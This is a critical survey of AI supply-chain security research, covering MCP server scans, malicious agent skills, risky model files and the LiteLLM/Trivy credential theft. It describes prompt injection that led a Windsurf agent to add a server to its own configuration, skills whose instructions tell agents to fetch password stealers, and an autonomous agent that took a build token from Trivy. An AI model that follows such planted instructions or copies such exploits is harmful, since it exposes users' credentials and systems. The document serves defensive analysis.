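The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Finding none does not prove that there is none, so Kraishan calculated an upper bound. When a search of n servers finds no cases, the top of the 95 per cent interval is

upper bound = z² ÷ (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. With n = 14,353, this is 3.84 ÷ 14,356.84, or about 0.027 per cent. If one server in every 3,700 contained poisoning that the scanner could recognise, a search of this size would very probably have found at least one.

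That bound covers only poisoning the scanner could recognise. The scanner looked for four patterns, including orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide an action from the user. A description that presents a harmful step as an ordinary requirement of the tool might match none of them. Because the scanner found no matches to check, Kraishan could not measure how well this part of it worked.

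The scanner also had fewer descriptions to read than the bound implies, because the 69,027 tool definitions it recovered came from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Using 4,238 as n raises the upper bound to about 0.09 per cent. The search excluded the third of registry entries without usable source code, and a hostile author has good reason not to publish any source code. A server running on its owner's machine can also send a description that differs from the one in its public code.

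The result nevertheless makes crude tool poisoning look rare in the official registry. That is consistent with MITRE's "Demonstrated" rating for poisoned descriptions.

### Registry entries that change silently

Kraishan also compared successive published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Each version record contains a description of the server and may list packages to install or an internet address to connect to. At least one of these items had changed for 51.1 per cent of these servers, and 40.6 per cent had at least one silent change under the same name.

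Most silent changes were probably trivial. The majority were rewritten descriptions, and the study counts every rewrite as silent, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or gives the server a new purpose. These descriptions are also separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, because the registry has no place for them. If the owner of the travel agency's weather server added a hidden instruction to its tool, the registry entry would not change.

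A change of host is more serious. Some 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent of those with several versions, kept their names but moved their internet address to a different host. Only about a third of version records include such an address, so the rate among servers that could move is probably higher. Kraishan believes that most of these moves are routine, such as a developer changing hosting company. But a takeover by an attacker would look the same in the registry, and MCP does not notify applications that the host has changed. An application that saved the old address at installation may go on using it, so the number of users affected depends on how often applications look up the name again, which the study did not measure.

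Of the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they were published. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. That goes too far, because the time is measured from publication, not installation. Developers may have been correcting their first attempt.

Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity match in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both. The comparison did not adjust for the size or age of the code, which were also associated with more matches, so silent changes may be a weaker warning sign than they appear.

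Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that users have to consent again when a server's host changes. Until then, applications can pin the version and host they first accepted and warn the user if either changes. The Model Context Protocol project's security group is also working on how a server can prove its identity. Such proof could expose an impostor, but it would not show that a server's rightful owner had turned hostile.

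### Servers running on the internet

Source code does not show whether anyone is running a server, or with what settings. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched for live MCP servers through registries, code-hosting sites, public records of web certificates and internet-wide scans. Four searches between 15 and 24 July 2026 found 640 servers that completed MCP's opening exchange. The company Censys had counted about 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints in a May scan, so the 640 are a small part of the total. They are also not a random sample.

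Padilla ran automated tests on 414 of the servers, checked the most convincing results by hand, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the developers. Of these, 19 were public when the paper appeared. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so 68 is not the number of vulnerable servers. One server put a user's search text directly into a database command. Another fetched any address it received, including an internal one that could give access to its owner's cloud account. A third inserted users' text into the instructions for its own model.

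The paper's most prominent figure is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8 per cent) did not use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account. Not all of these servers were open to anyone, because some required a fixed token or key instead, although Padilla found that these tokens were often empty or easy to guess. In the search of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23 per cent) let a caller use their tools without any credential.

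The method also inflates the 91.8 per cent figure, because it leaves out many of the servers with the strictest authentication. A server that required a login at first contact would not complete the opening exchange, so it was not audited.

Kraishan's figure for exposure without authentication, 6.8 per cent, is compatible with Padilla's much higher one because the two cover different sets of servers. Nearly three-quarters of the registry's version records offer a package to install, and a server that runs on the user's own machine often needs no login because only local programs can reach it. All of Padilla's servers were already responding to requests from the public internet.

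The two studies also measured different things. Kraishan's scanner looked for lines of code that open a server to the network or switch authentication off, and a program written without any authentication may contain no such lines. Padilla checked whether a running server used one particular login method. A server that requires a secret key, for example, would count towards the 91.8 per cent but not towards the 6.8 per cent.

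Padilla's automated tests also flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, whereas Kraishan had found none. Padilla's category is broader, since it includes tool lists that change during a session without notice. Padilla had not measured how often each test raises a false alarm, and describes the counts as provisional. In Kraishan's study, 44 per cent of the matches checked by hand were false alarms, so the 47 cases are weak evidence of real attacks.

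Padilla found 687 tools that appeared to run system commands on servers that required no authentication, and concluded that anyone could take over the machines behind them. The count is based on the tools' names, descriptions and declared inputs. Some of these tools may accept only a few harmless commands or run in an isolated environment, so the count does not establish how many machines an outsider could control.

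Many servers were also short-lived. Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) did not respond three days later. Some were probably temporary test versions, and others may just have been offline. Servers that Padilla had rated critical were more likely to remain, with 9 of 41 missing. Short lifetimes make vulnerabilities harder to fix, because a warning may arrive after a server has gone, and the same faulty code may reappear at another address.

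### Vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examined flaws that had already been reported. A search of the CVE catalogue for "MCP" returned 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. Most had nothing to do with AI, since the same initials are used in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24 vulnerabilities.

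Three kinds made up two thirds of the total:

- *Command injection* accounts for 7 cases.
- *Path traversal* (5 cases) lets a request reach files outside the folder that the program is supposed to use.
- *Remote code execution* (4 cases) lets an outsider run a program of their choice on someone else's machine. Command injection can have the same result, but the catalogue's classification separates them.

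The others included missing access checks, a password written into the code, and flaws that let a web page reach a program on the visitor's computer. He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities to software that did not properly check its input. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent such mistakes, and an attacker can often exploit them without deceiving a model. An agent adds another route, because hostile text it reads may lead it to send the harmful input itself.

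Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in client applications and five in software development kits (SDKs), the shared code from which developers build both. A flaw in an SDK can affect every product built with it, even if the product's developers made no mistakes. Three of the critical flaws were in Anthropic's own server for Git, a tool for managing versions of code. He et al. describe client flaws as mainly authentication and configuration problems, but in their own list they classify six of the eight as command injection or remote code execution.

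In the catalogue, 21 of the 24 vulnerabilities are rated critical or high. This does not show that most flaws in MCP software are severe, because people are more likely to report serious flaws and to examine well-known products. The catalogue also does not show what share of servers is vulnerable. Command injection is its most common entry but has the lowest corrected share of the weaknesses Kraishan found. Both results can be true because a few dozen faulty servers among thousands could produce many reports.

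### The dispute over starting local servers

He and colleagues argue that these flaws reflect a lack of security requirements in the MCP specification, not just isolated mistakes by developers. However, they classify only three of the 24 as involving a gap in the protocol. In spring 2026, the security company OX and Anthropic disagreed over a similar question of responsibility.

The dispute concerned MCP servers that run on the same machine as the application. The application starts such a server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the ordinary text channels between programs.

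OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes what it calls a critical flaw in MCP's design. Anthropic's official SDKs run whatever command they receive, even if it does not start an MCP server. The SDK then reports an error, but only after the command has run. This is harmless if only the developer can set the command. If a product lets its users set it, those users can run anything on the machine, and the SDK does not warn the developer about this.

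OX Security found the mistake in many products. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and listed ten vulnerable products, three of which had been patched by publication. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text from a website could make the AI agent add a server to its own configuration, and the editor ran that server's command without asking the user. The researchers also submitted a test version of a malicious server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it.

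The company estimated that the problem extended to more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. These figures measure how widely people use the shared code, not how many systems an attacker could control, since control requires a way for an outsider to influence the command.

Anthropic declined to change the design. It told the researchers that running a command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and said, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The reply is quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of the company. According to OX Security, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking the input. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used libraries that rely on the same method, gave similar answers.

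Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the reasoning behind this position. An application and a local server may run with the same privileges, so a malicious server can already run any code once someone has started it. The policy warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants to isolate a server must do so themselves. This is a sound answer to the complaint that a hostile local server can do harm, but it does not fully address OX Security's main concern, which was that an outsider can choose the command before any server has started.

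The two sides therefore agree on what the software does but disagree about whether shared code should guard against a predictable mistake by the developers who use it. The function's whole purpose is to start a program, and the SDK cannot determine where an application got the command, which supports Anthropic's position. But so many separate teams made the same mistake that the risk was evidently not obvious to them.

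OX Security proposed that the SDK run only commands from a fixed list that developers approve in advance, unless they set a clearly labelled option to allow arbitrary ones. That option would at least have warned developers who did not see the danger. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the company's research team, told TechTalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the proposed change would not make the protocol less useful.

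A list of approved commands is less certain to work. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had already restricted which commands users could enter, but the researchers bypassed this by using one of the permitted programs. OX Security cites this as evidence that filters in individual products are inadequate, but a list in the SDK would have the same weakness if it allowed the same program. Many local servers need general-purpose programs like it to start.

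According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic responded to the first report only by changing its security documentation, which now advises caution with stdio. The Model Context Protocol project has acknowledged a related gap in a proposal about one-click installation. The specification did not address applications that run a server's start-up command without showing it to the user, and the project proposes that they display the command and obtain consent. This would help someone who is about to install a hostile server, but it would not protect a company whose website lets strangers enter commands, because the attacker would be the one giving consent.

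## Scans of agent skills, model repositories and exposed AI services

Researchers have also scanned agent skills, model files and the servers that run AI. News reports about this work often confuse three things. A skill, model or service is vulnerable if it has a weakness that an outsider could use, malicious if its author built it to do harm, and exploited only if an attacker has used it against a real victim. Research papers sometimes use "exploited" more loosely. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), for example, counts a skill as exploited if a harmless test program runs through it in the researchers' isolated environment.

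### How a skill directs an agent

An agent first reads only a short description of each installed skill. When a task seems to call for a skill, the agent loads the skill's main text file and follows the full instructions in it, running any scripts with the user's permissions.

Unlike an ordinary software package, a skill can do harm without any code, because an agent following its written instructions can use the tools it already has to read files and send messages. Unit 42 points out that such a skill needs no conventional software exploit, since the agent acts through accounts the user has already logged in to. However, the instructions work only if the model follows them, whereas a script behaves the same way whichever model starts it.

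### The scan of 42,447 skills

Bhardwaj cites an analysis of 42,447 skills in which 26.1 per cent had at least one vulnerability. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected these skills for *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that list skills stored on GitHub. The 26.1 per cent applies to the 31,132 skills that remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and those whose files had disappeared. Most of these (88.5 per cent) contained no scripts.

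Software searched the skills for 14 risky patterns, and a language model then judged the matches. To check the results, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. Of the skills the system flagged, 86.7 per cent were vulnerable in the researchers' judgement, and it found 82.5 per cent of the vulnerable ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

so the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. The paper puts the true rate between 23 and 30 per cent.

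The definition of "vulnerable" matters more than these errors. It covers deliberately harmful code, careless mistakes and merely risky patterns, such as relying on a software package without specifying its exact version. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) applied a much stricter standard to 1,587 skills from 75 GitHub repositories. Three outside analysts reviewed the scanner's findings, and the researchers built a test attack for every vulnerability the analysts confirmed. This left 41 distinct vulnerabilities, or about one for every 39 skills. The samples also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

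Liu, Wang and colleagues also reported that 5.2 per cent of skills had patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, tested such suspicions by running suspect skills. The team collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026, used pattern matching to pick out 4,287 candidates, and ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that had done something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the collection. Many suspicious patterns evidently have innocent explanations. For instance, a program that reads a secret key may need it to log in.

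The 0.16 per cent is a lower bound, because each test lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more attacks in the full set. Another 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not activated during the test. A dormant trigger does not prove malice, but if all of them were harmful, the malicious share would be about 4 per cent.

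Bhardwaj describes the 157 malicious skills as independent support for the 26.1 per cent vulnerability rate. But the two figures come from studies that share several authors and measured different things.

Of the 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, 84.2 per cent were in the main text file and 8.5 per cent in scripts. In 110 of the skills, the attack downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, while 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code. The text file often held only the attacker's instruction to download something, so its large share of harmful elements does not mean that most attacks worked by manipulating a model.

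### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. A researcher checked every finding.

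Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and similar utilities. Their documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The trick could work on a person as well as on an agent, so it resembles an ordinary fake download more than a prompt injection. Koi counted listings and gave no figure for infected computers.

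By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from about 12 per cent to under 8 per cent. Other counts from the same registry vary widely:

- Bitdefender, another security company, estimated that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, as Unit 42 reports.
- Antiy, a Chinese security company, counted 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's history, according to Bhardwaj.
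- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 in a historical copy of ClawHub, because its authors did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

Copies cause much of the confusion. The 76 include identical skills republished under new names or accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that a few large campaigns dominated them. The number of malicious listings therefore depends more on how fast a few groups could upload copies than on how many attackers there were.

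Later scans of larger collections found much lower shares. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector on 150,000 skills from seven registries and reviewed every flagged skill by hand. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analysed ClawHub's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026. Its authors work for the registry's operator and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the registry's scanners. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories during the first half of 2026.

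| Count | Skills examined | Flagged or suspicious | Malicious | Basis for "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Not given | 341 (11.9%) | Researcher's check |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) | Test runs and two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | 150,000 | 620 (0.4%) | 400 (0.27%) | Manual review |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 25,504 (37.8%) | 206 (0.31%) | Automated verdict |
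| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 | Over 25,000 (2.8%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) | Blocked by ESET |

The four larger scans found fairly similar rates of malicious skills, between 1.5 and 3.5 per thousand. But they probably examined many of the same skills, and their detectors may have missed some malicious ones. They also exclude skills that a registry had already removed. Koi's much higher figure comes from one new registry during an attack campaign.

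The "suspicious" column varies far more because the word has no shared definition. ClawHub's review can mark a legitimate skill as suspicious if it has broad powers or does not disclose them properly. The registry's three scanners also gave different results. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 per cent of cases, and 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8 per cent of the skills with a malicious verdict, while NVIDIA's scanner, which examines a skill's instructions, flagged 6.8 per cent.

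Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks. Their conclusion is plausible, but they had no published human verdicts for comparison, and the language model that gave the final verdict had seen the scanners' results. *After the Party* (2026), another study of ClawHub, notes that a registry's use of a scanner does not show that the scanner is right.

### Cloned skills that later became malicious

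A scan cannot detect changes made to a skill after the scan. In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and the copies appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the skill files were still identical to the originals when the registry first recorded installs on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys.

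The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the setup document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read only the main file could have missed the attack. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills submitted to the service, describes concealment as a wider problem.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs but 22 days after the skills became malicious. The same attacker had published two ordinary packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and researchers caught each one within two hours.

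By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put the number in its headline as downloads, although the article explains that they are not unique users. The number of victims could be far smaller:

- *One user can add several installs.* The total combines the counters of related skills. Zenity Labs saw several individual counters near 300,000, and six of those would add up to about 1.7 million. That pattern would result if the same users had installed the whole set.
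- *Some installs came before the attack.* Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July received a clean copy, though a later update could have replaced it.
- *Installing a skill did not start the theft.* The agent also had to open the setup document and follow it, or the user had to run the attacker's altered copy of Paperclip.

The counter also misses some exposure, because copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines. In its own isolated tests, Zenity Labs received a working password stealer from the attacker's server, which shows that the skills were malicious and the attack was live. The company does not know how many people lost data. Zenity (2026) reported dozens of other malicious skills on 6 August, when it launched its own service for testing skills, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

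The security company AIR built a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and says it reached 26,000 agents, according to Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Nobody was harmed, so the figure measures only how far a malicious skill might spread.

### What a model download contains

A downloaded model is usually a folder containing several kinds of file. Besides the weights, which are the model's learned numbers, it may include:

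- configuration files, which describe the model's structure and set options for generating text;
- a prompt template, which arranges the instructions and the conversation in the form the model expects;
- code for loading the model or for processing its input and output.

A model's weights should be only numbers, but some file formats can also store instructions that run code. Pickle, a Python format long used by the training software PyTorch, stores steps for rebuilding a saved object, and those steps can call other functions. Opening a pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program. Newer formats that store only numbers remove this danger from the weights, but the same folder may also contain loading code, which some libraries run if the developer turns on an option to trust it.

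### Flagged models in public code

A dangerous model file does harm only when someone opens it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for projects that use such files. They searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1 per cent) in at least one project, with 21,313 references in total across 5,040 code repositories.

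Protect AI flags files that can run code when opened, hidden changes to a model's design, and unsafe operations while the model is running. Nguyen and colleagues call all the flagged models vulnerable and in one passage describe them as confirmed malicious, but their evidence is the database's flags. The most referenced model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The list also includes YOLO11, a widely used image-recognition model published under its developer's own name. Flags on models like these probably indicate a risky file format, not an attack.

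The count of 5,040 repositories also includes code that never runs in a finished product. To study how developers use the models, the researchers kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, or about 16 per cent of the original total. The lower count is a better guide to real use, although it may leave out affected projects that use the models in other programming languages.

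The most-referenced model outside testing was a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It appeared in 449 repositories and in 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Developers had also fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which used a safer file format. Fine-tuning software normally writes a new file, so a new model in the old format does not necessarily contain the same harmful code.

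The researchers found no recurring code pattern in which developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. They searched for common patterns and could have missed a few careful developers, but such checks are evidently uncommon. The study measured exposure and did not look for victims.

### Sound weights in an altered package

Checking a model's weights, for example with a checksum, does not detect an attack that changes only the files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes such an attack, which alters a configuration file and the code that handles the model's output. The two files change the final answer only in combination, so the attack is harder to find by inspecting either one separately. It worked across 15 language and image models.

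This was a laboratory demonstration, and the paper does not count altered packages in public repositories. The attack also requires a secret value on the machine where the model runs, which would limit who could use it. Anyone who runs a stranger's output-handling code has already given that stranger a way to attack. The experiment mainly adds evidence that reviewers could miss such an attack even if they examined each file.

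### AI services open to the internet

People who download a model may run it on a server that strangers can reach. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where AI software accepts requests. Only 2 per cent, or roughly 735, used HTTP authentication, which requires a credential before the server answers a web request.

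Some of the other 98 per cent may still have required a login, because an application can display its own login page without using such a gate. Others may have been offered to the public on purpose. As in Padilla's survey of MCP servers, the result depends heavily on which kind of login the test detects.

Mysterium VPN sells private internet connections, so it benefits from concern about exposure. Its count may still be right, but an academic or government survey with a published method would be stronger evidence. Censys's count of public MCP endpoints cannot confirm the total, because it also comes from a company and covers only one protocol.

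An exposed endpoint may have no known software flaw, or it may be vulnerable but never attacked. But if a model server actually accepts requests from anyone, a stranger can use the owner's computing hardware without exploiting a flaw. Depending on the program and its settings, the stranger may also be able to read other people's conversations or replace the model, but a count of endpoints does not show which ones allow this.

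## Case reports of tampered AI software

Investigations of individual incidents can trace an attack to a victim, which scans for weaknesses and suspicious listings seldom do. The best-documented incident in AI software began on 24 March 2026, when two altered releases of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM is an open-source library from the company BerriAI that lets an application call more than 100 AI models through one interface. Organisations can also run it as a gateway, a server that passes all their requests on to the companies hosting the models.

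### From a security scanner to an AI library

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner that finds known flaws in software. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build system, the service that tests and publishes their code. The build system often holds credentials such as passwords, keys and access tokens, so an altered scanner running there may be able to read them.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) together give this sequence:

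1. *Late February.* An autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and took a privileged access token. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but did not close off all access.
2. *19 March.* A criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish an altered version of Trivy. It also repointed 76 of the 77 version labels on a related GitHub component to harmful code. This was a silent change, because build systems that asked for a familiar version by name received something else.
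3. *By 24 March.* The group had a credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
4. *24 March, 10:39 UTC.* LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both contained code that stole credentials.

BerriAI, PyPI and the package's users had no obvious reason to be suspicious. BerriAI trusted its scanner, PyPI accepted a valid publishing credential, and users installed a package whose name they knew.

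The third step is the least certain. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in the company's build system. It installed Trivy without specifying a version, ran all its stages in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the leaked credential to Trivy.

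Outside investigators could not determine exactly how the altered version of Trivy reached LiteLLM. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs from the scanning job and found that every sampled run between 19 and 24 March installed a clean version. The company suggests that a developer or another job fetched the altered version from somewhere else, but could not identify the machine.

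Accounts differ on how the altered releases reached PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attacker bypassed the normal release process and uploaded them directly. Boost Security found no matching release labels on GitHub, which supports this account. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company CloudSEK instead reported that the compromised build had published them. CloudSEK told the publication that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. That explains how a credential stolen from a build could later be used for a direct upload, but not why CloudSEK reported that the build itself had published the releases.

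### Inside the altered releases

The harmful code in version 1.82.7 ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords, keys for AI models and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. It also tried to install a persistent backdoor, so the attackers could still have access after the package was removed.

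Some of the people affected had not chosen to install LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as a dependency, and those that did not specify a version would have fetched an altered release. BerriAI's hosted service and official LiteLLM container image used fixed versions and were safe.

Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch discovered the attack, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). SOCRadar reports that a mistake in the attackers' code made it start so many processes that it crashed machines, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

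The attackers then tried to suppress a public warning that a researcher had posted on the project's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. At 12:49 somebody closed it from the account of BerriAI's chief executive, which Boost Security concludes was under the attackers' control. Of the 334 comments on the warning, 293 were generic phrases, such as thanks for a helpful tip, posted from 123 accounts. Many of these accounts were years old and apparently belonged to real developers, so the attackers may have been using stolen logins. Between 12:58 and 13:01, somebody also used the chief executive's account to make 70 of BerriAI's private code repositories public.

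### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's developers reported that the altered releases were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and many later accounts repeat this figure. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the time at about three hours, and PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because its staff imposed the quarantine and have the registry's records. The first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the releases had been available for only 40 minutes, they would already have been gone by then.

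The download count also suggests that the altered releases were available for 152 minutes rather than 40. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of them. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, but PyPI estimates that all versions of LiteLLM together normally get only about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, or 46 per cent of the usual rate, which is plausible if a little under half of all installations asked for the newest version. InfoQ gives a lower figure of over 40,000 downloads, but for a single compromised version.

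None of these figures measures the number of victims. A build system may download the same package every time it runs, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. A single download may have exposed dozens of credentials, or none of any value.

### The 2,500 organisations

In August 2026, news reports said the LiteLLM attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations. The number came from CloudSEK, which had obtained a collection of files it believed TeamPCP had stolen. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) distinguishes potential exposure from confirmed theft. Kurmi (2026) analysed CloudSEK's published list in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, and SOCRadar also examined the records. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports figures from another company, Hudson Rock, for what appears to be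 the same collection.

| Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | Over 2,500 | Organisations potentially exposed |
| eSecurity Planet, citing Hudson Rock | 2,488 | Business domains linked to the files |
| SOCRadar | 2,188 | Organisations with an individual record |
| Kurmi | 2,186 | Organisations on CloudSEK's published list |

The totals are close because they describe much the same files, so they do not confirm one another independently.

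Most of the exposure also came before the altered LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations, or 95 per cent, appeared in the files before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after TeamPCP published the altered version of the Trivy scanner. Most of the organisations on the list were therefore exposed through Trivy. SecurityWeek (2026) attributed the 2,500 organisations to LiteLLM in a headline on 12 August and to Trivy two days later. SOCRadar's headline still attributes them to LiteLLM.

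That leaves 103 organisations that first appeared on 24 March. Some of these may also have lost data through Trivy, and some of the other 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM later and lost more data. The collection consists mainly of files from build systems, so it could miss a developer who installed LiteLLM on a laptop. It therefore cannot provide a reliable count of LiteLLM's victims, which could be higher or lower than 103.

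A second figure, 434,000, has caused similar confusion. CloudSEK's timeline gives it as the number of potentially exposed build pipelines, but the company told The Hacker News that it counts captured files and data thefts, not distinct pipelines. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports 434,000 affected pipelines and attributes all of them to LiteLLM.

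The list includes NVIDIA, Cisco, Siemens and Volkswagen. A "high confidence" label means only that a file probably came from the named organisation's systems. Volkswagen's entry, for example, contains 2,242 recorded runs but no exposed secrets. The number of secrets is not a good measure of damage either, since one entry has 3,459 secrets from six files.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that by early April 2026 Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had harmed it. Mercor could investigate its own systems, but its statement is not independent evidence of how many other companies were affected.

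Mercor's investigation found that the harmful code let an intruder access some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and download personal information, according to the *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) it sent to affected people on 25 June. PyPI had removed the altered releases on 24 March, so the intruder kept access for most of a week afterwards.

The notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which would fit Trivy better. This may be a drafting mistake, since Mercor had already named LiteLLM in April and the intrusion's start date is consistent with that account.

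The extent of the theft is less clear. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including source code, recorded interviews and identity documents. Fortune also mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their AI projects. In its notice, Mercor confirmed a theft of personal data but neither of these larger claims.

The Trivy compromise also harmed organisations in ways that did not involve LiteLLM. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, concluded with high confidence that intruders had used the compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, and that they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. TeamPCP also used stolen credentials to attack more software. Datadog traced the campaign to JavaScript packages and products from the security company Checkmarx, then to LiteLLM,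 and on 27 March to Telnyx, a telephone-services library.

In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals connected with TeamPCP would probably keep using the stolen credentials long after the theft. SOCRadar found a seller advertising the campaign's data on Telegram, and reports that the security company Sophos has confirmed at least one ransomware attack using credentials from TeamPCP.

### Why attackers want an AI gateway

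The attackers in this chain altered ordinary software and stole credentials, and no one attacked a model. TeamPCP did not poison training data or alter a model's weights. Nor did it plant text for a model to read, as an intruder had done in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The agent that took the first token from Trivy was used to carry out the attack and was not a target.

Even so, a gateway such as LiteLLM is a particularly useful place to steal from. An application that calls one model needs only one key, but a gateway that serves a whole organisation may hold keys for every model provider the organisation uses, along with passwords for the databases that record usage and settings. An attacker who controls the gateway may also be able to read the prompts and answers passing through it. Assured (2026) describes credentials as "collecting around gateways" as AI tools move into everyday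 use.

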